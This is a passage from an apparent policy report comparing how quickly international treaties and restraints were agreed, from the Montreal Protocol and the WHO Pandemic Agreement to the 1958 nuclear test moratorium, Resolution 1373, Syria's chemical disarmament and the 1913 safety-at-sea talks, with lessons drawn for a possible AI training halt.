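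This design probably shortened the talks considerably. A government that thought a 50% cut was too small could expect to ask for more in 1990, and one that thought it was too large could hope that the science would support a smaller one. When parties will soon review a limit, they also gain less from getting the terms they want in the first agreement, which in Fearon's model shortens the delay before they agree.

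However, the original protocol was too weak. Its schedule would have let developed countries keep producing CFCs at half the 1986 level indefinitely. Scientists later found that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been permanent even if chlorine in the atmosphere had stabilised. The protocol succeeded because its parties quickly revised it as the evidence improved and substitutes became cheaper.

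Starting with modest limits suits a harm that builds up over decades, because even a partial cut in CFCs reduced the damage. It suits an AI halt less well if a single training run could be dangerous, as some advocates of a halt fear. The adjustment procedure may be easier to borrow, because governments could use it to lower a FLOP limit as algorithms improve, without having to ratify each change.

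## Writing a new text among all states: the WHO Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement sets out how states should prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, adopted it on 20 May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency. No government can sign it yet, because negotiators have not finished an annex on sharing pathogens and the medicines that companies develop from them.

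The negotiators of 1963, 1986 and 1987 started from a draft treaty or from guidelines that they could quickly turn into one. The pandemic negotiators had no such text, and all of WHO's more than 190 member states could take part. Of the main cases, this one is closest to what governments would face if they had to write an AI halt agreement from scratch.

### From the emergency to an incomplete treaty

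| Event | Date | Months after the emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|
| WHO declares an international emergency | 30 January 2020 | 0 |
| Leaders from several regions call for a treaty | March 2021 | 14 |
| Assembly gives the mandate | 1 December 2021 | 22 |
| Negotiators receive a first full draft | February 2023 | 36 |
| Negotiators miss their deadline | May 2024 | 52 |
| Negotiators agree on a text | 16 April 2025 | 62 |
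| Assembly adopts the agreement without its annex | 20 May 2025 | 64 |
| First deadline for the annex | May 2026 | 76 |
| Current deadline for the annex | May 2027 | 88 |

Governments took 22 months to decide to negotiate, whereas the IAEA's Board ordered the drafting of the Chernobyl conventions 25 days after the accident. Political leaders, with the European Council at the forefront, called for a treaty in March 2021, according to the *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026) from The Independent Panel, which reviewed the world's response to COVID-19. The Assembly then created a negotiating body open to every member state. That body took 40 months from its mandate to agree on a text, compared with an average of 28 months for the trade agreements that Moser and Rose timed.

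At the deadline in May 2024, delegates had a long draft full of disputed passages. WHO marked text with initial agreement in green and text with "initial convergence" in yellow, and put competing wording in brackets. Even the green text was provisional, because the delegates had the rule that nothing was agreed until everything was. The Assembly gave the delegates up to one more year to finish.

The negotiations ended quickly by comparison. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025) describes just two rounds of talks in 2025. In February the Bureau, the six officials who led the process, brought a new text. In April delegates met into the early hours every night for a week, and on the last day they worked for more than 24 hours. They settled everything except technology transfer, which means giving manufacturers in other countries the know-how to make a product.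 After a three-day break they resolved that with a footnote defining "as mutually agreed", and WHO (2025) timed the final text at 01:57 on 16 April.

Slovakia then unexpectedly demanded a vote in the Assembly. In committee, 124 countries voted for the agreement, none voted against it, and 11 abstained. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day.

### Why no government can sign

Negotiators reached agreement in April 2025 partly by postponing the details of the hardest subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Article 12 of the treaty contains the principles of a PABS system, and an annex is to specify who must share what, when, and under which contracts. In the resolution adopting the agreement, WHO (2025) created a working group to write the annex and noted that the treaty would open for signature only after the Assembly had adopted the annex.

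Earlier negotiators had also postponed hard questions. The Vienna Convention left out limits on CFCs, and the Chernobyl conventions left out compensation, but states could join those treaties anyway. The pandemic negotiators decided that states could not join the agreement until the missing annex was adopted. Countries that wanted guaranteed vaccines probably feared that others would lose interest in the annex once the rest of the agreement was in force.

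Because governments cannot sign the agreement, they do not have even a signatory's interim duty to avoid defeating its purpose. If a pandemic begins before the agreement takes effect, the Assembly's resolution urges states to follow its provisions voluntarily. The resolution does not say what happens if states fail to agree on the annex, and Greenup and colleagues include a warning that the annex should not hold up the agreement indefinitely.

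The adoption date therefore makes the negotiation look shorter than it was. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, states will have completed the text more than seven years after the emergency began. The agreement then requires 60 ratifications, which Greenup and colleagues expect could take years. If states agreed on an AI halt but postponed its verification rules on the same terms, developers could lawfully keep training in the meantime.

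### What each side wants from the annex

Suppose a hospital finds patients with an unknown virus. A national laboratory isolates it and reads its genetic sequence. Companies abroad can begin designing tests and vaccines from the sequence, and they use samples of the virus to check that these work. When a vaccine goes on sale months later, the first doses go to the governments that ordered first, and the manufacturer may need nothing more from the country that found the virus.

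That country has the most bargaining power before it shares anything, but everyone is safer if it shares at once. It can claim a say over sharing because the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. Developing countries therefore want companies to accept binding obligations before receiving samples or sequences. They argue from their experience of COVID-19, when wealthy countries bought up the early vaccines and poorer ones could not get doses even for health workers, as Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* recounts.

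The agreement already contains part of a bargain. During a pandemic emergency, manufacturers that join the system must reserve 20% of their production of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests for WHO to distribute, half as a donation and half for sale at affordable prices. A company making 500 million doses would give WHO 50 million and sell it another 50 million at a price still to be negotiated. Companies that do not join have no such obligation, so how much WHO receives depends on how many join and on whether it can enforce its contracts with them.

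Producing countries and their industries worry about the conditions for joining the system. The European Union says it must encourage research and attract companies. The international pharmaceutical federation, quoted in Cullinan's *Tense Start to Final Pandemic Agreement Talks* (2026), argues that voluntary collaboration has worked best and that financial obligations could slow the sharing of pathogens. The federation has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the risk is real, because a vaccine may come later for everyone if scientists must wait for a signed contract before downloading a sequence.

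*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a briefing for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, describes a further weakness in the developing countries' plan. Withholding a pathogen gives a country little leverage if the company can get it elsewhere, and pathogens cross borders. It may also be impossible to prove which sequence a company used. Love would impose the obligations when a company seeks approval to sell its product, because governments control that step wherever the pathogen came from. In November 2026 Pakistan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region, answered a similar argument by saying that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

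Technology transfer raises the same conflict over a longer period, because a factory with the necessary know-how can supply its region in the next pandemic as well as the current one. In April 2025 some countries wanted a way to compel companies to share manufacturing know-how in a crisis, while others insisted that all transfer be voluntary. States settled that article with the footnote, but in May 2026 Nigeria was again asking for technology transfer and manufacturing licences to be obligations, this time in the annex.

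### The disputes of late 2026

The working group missed its first deadline, in May 2026, and the Assembly extended its mandate by a year. In July the group received two rival designs, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union. Buder (2026) compares them in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, written for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

| | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
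|---|---|---|
| Control of samples and data | Stays with provider countries, through national and regional institutions | Stays with existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| Terms for users | Binding obligations from the start | Several access routes with different conditions |
| Priority | State control | Easy participation and fast research |

Both models include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, recognised sequence databases, permanent identifiers that link a sequence to its sample, and binding contracts. The dispute about contracts is narrower than some speeches suggest. Developing countries want the annex to contain complete standard contracts, and more than 80 states proposed drafts in December 2025. Under the alternative, the annex would set binding minimum terms, which WHO would use to negotiate with each manufacturer.

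At the opening of the 14–18 September 2026 meeting, almost every regional group that spoke asked for standard contracts. The European Union did not speak then, but *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU opposes them and that its chief negotiator has called the approach "transactional". Indonesia answered that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to.

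Delegates spent much of that week on definitions. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes the discussions for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. States had moved towards using both a list and a risk assessment to identify pathogens with pandemic potential, but they still disagreed over whether the definition should say "including" or "comprised of". Most developed countries wanted "including", which leaves the system open to other pathogens, whereas "comprised of" closes it so that a government knows in advance what it may have to share.

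They also disagreed about timing. Many countries, especially developed ones, wanted governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. Others wanted a risk assessment first, arguing that the new viruses scientists find in remote animal populations sometimes don't yet threaten anyone. Delegates broadly agreed on the steps that should follow a discovery, from assessment to making the material available, but not on whether any of these steps would be legally required.

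Another obstacle was disagreement over benefits in emergencies smaller than a pandemic. The draft discussed in May 2026 provided for donations only during a pandemic, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Talks Extended*. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause a lesser international emergency, but without promising medicines at that stage. One developing-country delegate told the Third World Network that governments would not accept a duty to share pathogens on those terms.

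Positions had changed little when the next meeting opened on 2 November. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, again called access and benefit-sharing "two inseparable pillars" and asked delegates to discuss the federated model. Anne-Claire Amprou, the diplomat in the title, had co-chaired the last stage of the main negotiation. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates they needed only a workable system that they could strengthen later, not a perfect one.

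The meeting ended without an agreed annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, restates the aim of submitting the annex to the Assembly in May 2027. A special session could adopt it sooner, but in July people close to the talks already thought that unlikely. Outsiders cannot easily judge how close the delegates are to agreement. Patnaik (2026), in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information*, complains that journalists could not attend the September talks, so public accounts rely on opening statements and on what delegates choose to tell sympathetic organisations.

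### What took the time

The best-supported explanation for the delay is that states disagreed over who would bear the costs. Technology transfer was the last unresolved issue in April 2025, negotiators had to put pathogen sharing in an annex, and in 2026 the same groups of countries were still divided over binding contracts. The delegates did not lack meeting time. The working group's formal meetings before the May 2026 deadline add up to 34 days, based on WHO's timetable and the dates of the session added in April, compared with 26 days for the whole Montreal Protocol negotiation.

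The lack of a starting text also slowed the negotiations. The first full draft took 14 months from the mandate, about a third of the time it took to reach an agreed text. A ready draft might have saved most of those months. States spent the remaining 26 months negotiating from the draft.

The annex shows more clearly that a draft is not enough to secure agreement. Its negotiators had Article 12 to work from, and a partial model in WHO's 2011 framework for influenza, under which manufacturers sign contracts in return for virus samples. They had the Bureau's draft by November 2025 and the proposed standard contracts a month later, but a year after that they still had not reached agreement.

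A new draft can even cause delay. On 9 March 2026, two weeks before what was supposed to be the final round, the Bureau circulated a new draft of the annex. African delegations refused to negotiate from it because they had not had time to consult their capitals, so the round began with a dispute over which text to use. It ended with the older draft as the basis for talks and the new one as a reference document.

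The role of **consensus** is harder to assess. Buder points out that WHO's constitution allows the Assembly to adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so states chose to work by consensus. After the failure in May 2026, Colombia proposed voting on disputed points once a majority had formed. The Africa Group and the Group for Equity, an alliance of mostly developing countries, overlap and have at most 83 members between them. They would have needed allies to win a vote, but might well have found them, since other regions took similar positions.

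It is unclear whether voting would have produced a working system sooner. The countries most likely to lose such a vote include those where large vaccine manufacturers operate, and these countries could decline to ratify the agreement.

The number of governments probably lengthened the talks, as it does for trade agreements, but this case cannot show by how much. Delegates mostly spoke through regional groups, which reduced the number of positions, but the groups then had to consult their members. This is partly why the draft of 9 March caused such trouble.

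The **US withdrawal** from WHO explains little of the delay up to 2025. The United States was still taking part when negotiators missed the May 2024 deadline, and the first round without it was in February 2025. The other states reached agreement two months later. Greenup and colleagues report that some observers suggested the American absence, along with cuts to health funding, made delegations more constructive. That is a guess about motives, and negotiators have since failed to agree on the annex without the Americans present. The withdrawal is more likely to do harm later, because a system for sharing vaccines is less useful without one of the main countries that make them.

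Some domestic opposition was visible when the agreement was adopted. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said it violated national sovereignty, and Slovakia forced the vote in May 2025, which delayed adoption by a day at most. Slovakia was one of 11 countries that abstained, along with Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Israel, Iran and Russia. According to Third World Network (2025), several abstained because they had not completed their domestic procedures or because the annex was missing, while others disliked the content. Opposition at home may also have made some delegations more cautious in earlier rounds, but we cannot tell that from the votes. It is more likely to matter at ratification.

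The dates poorly fit the common and plausible belief that governments lost interest as COVID-19 receded, although one of the agreement's architects did warn against losing momentum in September 2026 (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Governments did not negotiate at all during the first 22 months of the pandemic, when attention was at its height, perhaps because the same health officials were fighting the disease. They agreed on the main text in the sixth year. New outbreaks did not hurry them either. Spain cited hantavirus and Ebola in May 2026 as reasons to finish, and health authorities were responding to an Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of Congo while the September talks went on.

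### The health regulations, amended from an existing text

While governments were negotiating the Pandemic Agreement, they also revised the International Health Regulations, which are binding WHO rules on how states detect and report outbreaks. The present form of these rules dates from 2005. The Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, a week after the Pandemic Agreement's negotiators missed their deadline.

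| | Health-regulation amendments | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | Regulations of 2005 | None |
| Mandate | May 2022 | December 2021 |
| Adoption | June 2024 | May 2025, without the annex |
| Mandate to adoption | 2 years | Almost 3½ years |
| How states become bound | Automatically, unless they reject the amendments in time | By ratifying, once 60 have done so |
| Entry into force | 19 September 2025 for most states | Not yet open for signature |

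The Pandemic Agreement and the amendments to the International Health Regulations make an unusually close comparison. The same governments negotiated both at WHO after the same crisis, and aimed to finish both for the Assembly of May 2024. The negotiators amending the existing regulations finished about a year before those writing the new agreement, despite receiving their mandate later. The amendments have also taken effect, since the regulations bind a state unless it objects and WHO did not have to wait for dozens of parliaments to approve them.

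The comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the existing text, because the subjects also differed. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) credits the amendments with better detection of health threats and improved access to finance and medical products. The amendments do not require manufacturers to hand over a fixed share of their output. Governments could accept modest language on access in the regulations, knowing that they would fight over binding shares in the other negotiation. Without that second negotiation, the amendments might have taken longer.

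The amendments were not quick by the standards of 1986 either. They were adopted four years and four months after the emergency declaration, and delegates worked until the last hour to finish. The procedure for bringing them into force may be the more useful lesson. An existing treaty that lets its parties accept changes by staying silent can save years after adoption, even if agreeing on the changes takes just as long.

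### The case for going slowly

Some delegations reject the criticism that the annex talks have been too slow. In March 2026 Pakistan warned against rushing just to "manufacture a multilateral success", and said that a weak or unbalanced annex would undermine the system. Nigeria wanted delegates to resolve their disagreements instead of finding wording that hides them. In May, Namibia warned that if the annex said countries "shall" share pathogens but gave companies "options" for sharing benefits, governments themselves would have written inequity into international law.

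By September 2026, some delegations were telling Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, also welcomed the extra year. But South Centre (2026) argues that the talks could have ended sooner if they had started from developing countries' proposals. The European Union could say the same of its own proposals, since either side's draft would have led to agreement sooner if the other side had accepted it.

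The strongest argument for patience is that a country that accepts a duty to share pathogens immediately has little left to bargain with for better terms later. Developing countries also made a definite gain from the extension, because the Assembly's decision of May 2026 expressly added binding contracts with WHO to what the working group must produce. Buder sees this as limiting how far benefit-sharing can rest on voluntary promises.

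In March, Tedros had argued against an extension, saying that more time would not change fundamental positions and that the political climate was getting worse. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, told the same meeting that the hardest issues depended on willingness to find solutions, not on time, but that delegates should not lower their standards to meet a deadline. Eight months later, the main positions had barely moved. This supports Tedros's view of the effect of delay, but it does not show that the annex on offer in March was worth accepting.

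Much of the risk of delay falls on the countries that are holding out for better terms. If a pandemic begins before the agreement is in force, they will have no treaty right to a share of the vaccines. Manufacturers and wealthy governments could again sign the first contracts with each other, as they did in 2020.

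## Restraints agreed faster than a treaty

States have sometimes restrained themselves or one another within weeks by means other than negotiating a new treaty like the Pandemic Agreement. Rival leaders have made matching promises, the United Nations Security Council has issued orders, and a country under threat of attack has joined a treaty concluded years earlier. Each method leaves out something a negotiated treaty would normally contain.

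### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without signing anything. The Soviet Union announced a halt first, on 31 March 1958, but reserved the right to resume if the others kept testing. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States went ahead with one it had been about to begin. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that Moscow had announced the halt "in bold headlines" and the exception "in small type".

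That August, the scientists meeting in Geneva concluded that governments could police a test ban. The next day, 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). As part of a treaty, he would then extend the halt a year at a time if an agreed inspection system was working and wider arms control was progressing. The Soviet government accepted about a week later.

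The halt was to begin with the talks on 31 October, ten weeks after the offer, and all three countries used the interval for last-minute tests. The Soviet Union then tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower replied on 7 November that this released the United States from its promise, but that the country would not test for the time being (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). The Soviet tests stopped. If Eisenhower had resumed testing in response, the moratorium might have ended in its second week.

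Nobody carried out inspections. Each government relied on its own instruments, which could not show whether another country was preparing to test.

The American promise not to test nuclear weapons expired at the end of 1959, with neither a treaty nor an inspection system in place. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The moratorium then continued with no end date and with advance notice as its only condition. Laboratories continued weapons research. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

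The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after two years and ten months without a test, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin. Burr and Montford find that Khrushchev and Kennedy were both under pressure from their militaries to resume, and that Khrushchev did so first. In a televised address in March 1962, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had carried out more than 40 tests in two months, after many more months of secret preparation. The United States resumed underground testing by mid-September 1961, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed.

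After 353 negotiating sessions, Kennedy resolved "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected stopping again while keeping American test teams on standby, because the best scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never happen. Kennedy was defending an unpopular decision to test, so he had good reason to emphasize Soviet bad faith. But no country could run 40 tests in two months without long preparation, and the American delay shows how much the unprepared side could lose.

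Kennedy did accept a much shorter pause. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests during test ban talks in Washington and New York (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). He kept the test programme ready to restart at any time and refused another indefinite moratorium. The talks failed, and American underground testing resumed in February.

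### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but while it lasted American officials did not know who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union also looked likely to break up. The officials worried most about tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use in battle such as artillery shells, mines and small missiles. These were easier to steal than long-range missiles, and no treaty limited their numbers.

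President George H.W. Bush asked for new disarmament proposals in early September and announced the result on television on 27 September. Gorbachev replied eight days later, on 5 October. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* lists what each leader promised.

| Weapons | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range, ground-launched | Destroy all | Destroy artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads |
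| Tactical weapons on surface ships and attack submarines | Remove all, then destroy some and store the rest | The same |
| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range missiles | Take off alert those due for removal under the START treaty | Take 503 off alert |
| Nuclear tests | No promise | None for a year |

Bush wanted to avoid long negotiations, and neither leader needed a legislature's approval. Small teams developed both positions. The State Department was left out of work on the American position until the last moment, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*.

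The ideas predated the crisis. The American military's Joint Staff had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery, which was expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete now that conventional weapons were more accurate, though civilian officials in the Defense Department had opposed this. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s. The National Security Archive (2016) adds that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. These proposals were not a prepared text, but they let Bush's advisers choose among options that officials had already studied.

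The withdrawals were enormous, though nobody outside the two governments knows their exact size. Corin puts them at perhaps 17,000 weapons and cites estimates by Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton. Handler estimates that the American stock fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and the Russian stock from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590, a combined fall of about 16,900 to 23,600. Sokov and Potter, writing in 2018, credit the declarations with removing at least 25,000. The estimates differ so much because the Soviet Union never disclosed how many weapons it had at the start, which also makes it hard to interpret Russia's later statement that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75%.

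The declarations provided for no inspections or exchange of data, and they defined few terms. Both leaders promised to move some warheads to "central storage", a term whose ambiguity a lawyer drafting a treaty would probably have noticed. The United States took it to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the warheads. Russia took it to mean any site run by the Defence Ministry department that guards nuclear weapons, including some on naval bases.

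Both countries also missed their own deadlines. The United States finished in 2003, five years late. Russia had planned to finish in 2000 but probably finished around 2006 or 2007. In late 2004 the Russian government said it no longer considered itself bound, but it kept dismantling warheads, and in 2018 it described the promises as fully relevant. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports a later American finding that Russia was complying with them.

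Sceptics object that the two countries would have scrapped these weapons anyway. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, argued in 1999 that the Russian ones were becoming obsolete, and the Soviet military had already moved many of them back to Russia before the coup. That probably explains why the two leaders could act so fast, and it makes the declarations weaker evidence that rivals will quickly give up something they still want. The declarations still encouraged both countries to withdraw the weapons while the Soviet state was falling apart.

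### Resolution 1373

Presidents can make promises only for their own countries, but under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter the Security Council can make decisions on threats to international peace that bind every UN member, including those that have not agreed. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain.

On the night of 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 in a three-minute meeting. The resolution, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), requires all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets without delay, deny terrorists safe haven and prevent their movement across borders. It also set up a committee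 of all fifteen Council members to monitor compliance and gave states 90 days to report what they had done. The resolution has no end date and is still in force.

The three minutes covered only the formal vote, and the drafters drew on existing material. Stromseth, in *The Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Role*, finds that some of the Council's measures after the attacks built on its earlier work against terrorism, while others were significant innovations. The clause on financing closely follows the definition of the crime in a 1999 convention on the same subject. The new step was to make such duties compulsory for every country at once, without tying them to a particular conflict or offending government.

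The sponsors saved time by leaving out a definition of terrorism, which diplomats had been arguing over in separate talks on a comprehensive anti-terrorism convention. Each government could therefore decide for itself who counted as a terrorist, and the committee depended heavily on what governments chose to report.

The attacks also prompted governments to sign treaties they had neglected. In the next three months, the number of signatories to the 1999 financing convention rose from 42 to 131, according to Elsig and Milewicz in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*. The convention entered into force in April 2002, seven months after the attacks, but many of the new signatories were slow to ratify it. Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 multilateral treaties and found that countries with more diplomats at the negotiations were more likely to sign, but not necessarily to ratify. Diplomats can recommend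 signing, but they have little influence over the domestic politics that ratification depends on.

Resolution 1373 also required little of the five permanent members, whose votes mattered most. It was aimed mainly at private groups, and none of the five had to give up a weapon or an industry. In 2004 the Council used the same power to make states keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such groups, and the permanent members again kept their own arsenals.

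### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. On 14 September, 24 days after the attack, the American and Russian foreign ministers concluded three days of talks in Geneva by announcing a framework for destroying the weapons.

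The framework, a plan between two outside powers, gave Syria a week to list its chemical weapons and until mid-2014 to get rid of them. Two decisions on 27 September gave the plan legal force. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague, approved a detailed timetable. Hours later the Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which obliged Syria to comply and to admit inspectors.

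The Chemical Weapons Convention already defined chemical weapons and set out how to destroy them and what inspectors could demand to see, so neither body had to work this out. States had finished writing it in 1992, after more than a decade of negotiation. Syria deposited its instrument of accession on the day of the framework and agreed to apply the convention provisionally for the month before it took effect for Syria. The OPCW also had trained inspectors, who reached Damascus on 1 October, 41 days after the attack and sooner than any new treaty could have put them there.

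Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country on 23 June 2014. Destroying them, mostly abroad, took longer, but the declared stockpile is gone. The weak point was the Syrian government's own declaration, in which OPCW staff kept finding gaps. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators for the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

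Under Resolution 2118, Syria faced further measures if it cheated, but imposing them required another Security Council vote. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after the threat of air strikes that had brought Syria into the convention.

### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to transmit, translate and decode. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up a direct teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow. The memorandum took effect at once, without ratification, and the line opened on 30 August.

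An annex set out the equipment, the routes and who would pay for what. Operators checked the link by sending each other test messages around the clock. The two governments added satellite circuits under a 1971 agreement, and the hotline stayed in use after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Even this modest agreement took almost eight months from the end of the missile crisis, though only about eleven weeks after the Soviet Union accepted the idea in April. It was hardly a restraint, since neither side had to stop doing anything. It helps a treaty mainly indirectly, because governments that can reach each other quickly are less likely to mistake an accident for a violation.

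### What each route gives up

| Restraint | Time taken | Legal force | Detail | Checks | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | 10 weeks from American offer to start | None | Almost none | Each side's own instruments | Collapsed after 2 years 10 months |
| 1991 withdrawals | 37 days from the coup's collapse to Bush's speech, then 8 to the reply | None | Types of weapon, few totals | None agreed | Most of the weapons are gone |
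| Resolution 1373 | 17 days from the attacks | Binds all UN members | Broad duties, no definition of terrorism | Reports by governments | Still in force |
| Syria | 37 days from the attack to binding decisions | Binding on Syria | Full, from an existing treaty | International inspectors | Declared weapons destroyed, others probably kept |
| Hotline | 235 days from the end of the missile crisis | Binding on signature | Technical annex | Test messages | Updated and kept |

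Only Syria's disarmament combined speed, detail and inspection, and its detailed rules and inspection system came from a treaty that had taken more than ten years to write. Syria was also a small country facing a military threat, and its main ally had agreed to the plan. Neither Washington nor Moscow could have put that kind of pressure on the other in 1958.

Security Council orders have the strongest legal force of any restraint available at short notice, but any permanent member can veto them, including those addressed to itself. Rival great powers that want to restrain each other within days must therefore rely mainly on declarations. Corin points out that the United States or the Soviet Union could have abandoned its 1991 promises without notifying the other, whereas treaties usually require notice of withdrawal.

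The 1991 promises still held up better than the test moratorium, although neither was binding, partly because a government that has dismantled a warhead must build another to break its promise. A government that has only stopped testing can resume with a single explosion. In this respect an interim AI stop would be more like the test moratorium, since developers would keep their chips and could restart training.

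### Whether a quick stop helps or delays a treaty

Supporters of a declared stop argue that it gives negotiators time to work on definitions and inspections while the dangerous activity is suspended, and that no side gains by prolonging the talks. The test moratorium gives this argument some support. By the spring of 1960, eighteen months into the halt, the three governments had agreed on most of a treaty. The treaty failed because of the U-2 incident, not because anyone had broken the moratorium.

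After the nuclear testing moratorium collapsed, testing resumed at a faster rate than before. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958, and more than 200 tests of all kinds by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1961 and 1962 alone. The moratorium had probably only postponed some of these later tests, but the Berlin crisis and newer weapon designs would have raised the number anyway.

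A stop can also weaken the incentive to finish the treaty. Kennedy believed this had happened at Geneva. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to end Western tests, and those had already stopped without it admitting a single inspector, so it had little reason to accept inspections in a treaty.

Fearon's model gives a sense of how large this effect could be. In his example, two states that each pay a yearly cost of 5 for having no agreement take one year on average to settle. Suppose a moratorium halves that cost for both:

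1 / (0.1 × [1 + 2.5 + 2.5 − 1]) = 2 years

The expected delay doubles from one year to two. In the model, the chance that talks are still going after t years is then e^(−t/2). A moratorium that lasts two years and ten months, as the one on testing did, therefore has a 24% chance of ending before the states agree, compared with 6% when the expected delay is one year. These numbers are illustrative, and the slower talks do less harm while the moratorium holds. The danger is greatest when a moratorium relieves enough pressure to slow the negotiators down but is too fragile to last until they finish.

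The 1991 declarations never led to a treaty on tactical weapons. Gorbachev had proposed a binding, verifiable one in the speech announcing his withdrawals, but Sokov and Potter report that the United States was not prepared to negotiate it. The American and Russian presidents agreed in 1997 to include tactical weapons in future arms talks, but the consultations that followed ended in 2000 without result. The Soviet Union ceased to exist less than three months after Gorbachev's offer, and that alone might have prevented a treaty, so the lack of one doesn't show that the quick promises removed the urgency.

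After Resolution 1373, by contrast, states came under more pressure to join the existing conventions. The Council had urged them to join, and they could sign a finished text immediately. The comprehensive anti-terrorism convention was still unfinished, and more than twenty years later its drafters had not agreed on a definition of terrorism.

The most successful pause began in June 1963, when Kennedy promised to hold off atmospheric nuclear testing. The promise covered only tests that outsiders could detect. A draft treaty already existed, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a text 45 days later, so the pause didn't depend on the promise alone for long.

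## Why some crises bring treaties quickly, slowly or not at all

Almost every crisis described so far ended in some kind of agreement. That makes it hard to tell why some agreements came faster than others, because a feature they share may be just as common among crises that produced no agreement. Three less famous treaties and three crises that produced no treaty allow a better comparison.

### The *Titanic* and safety at sea

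In April 1912 the British liner *Titanic* struck an iceberg and sank, killing about 1,500 people. By 13 May the German government had proposed international negotiations on safety at sea, according to the prime minister's answer in Hansard (1912), the record of the British Parliament. The talks opened eighteen months later. Meanwhile, British expert committees studied lifeboats and ship construction, and Britain planned to send their reports to the other governments as working material.

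Delegates from 13 countries met in London on 12 November 1913, according to Otago Witness' *Safety at Sea* (1913), or on 23 November, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. They signed a convention on 20 January 1914, 21 months after the Titanic sank and ten weeks after the talks began, if the earlier date is right. The Spectator (1914) praised how quickly they had agreed on such a technical subject, and noted that their rules went further than the British committees had recommended.

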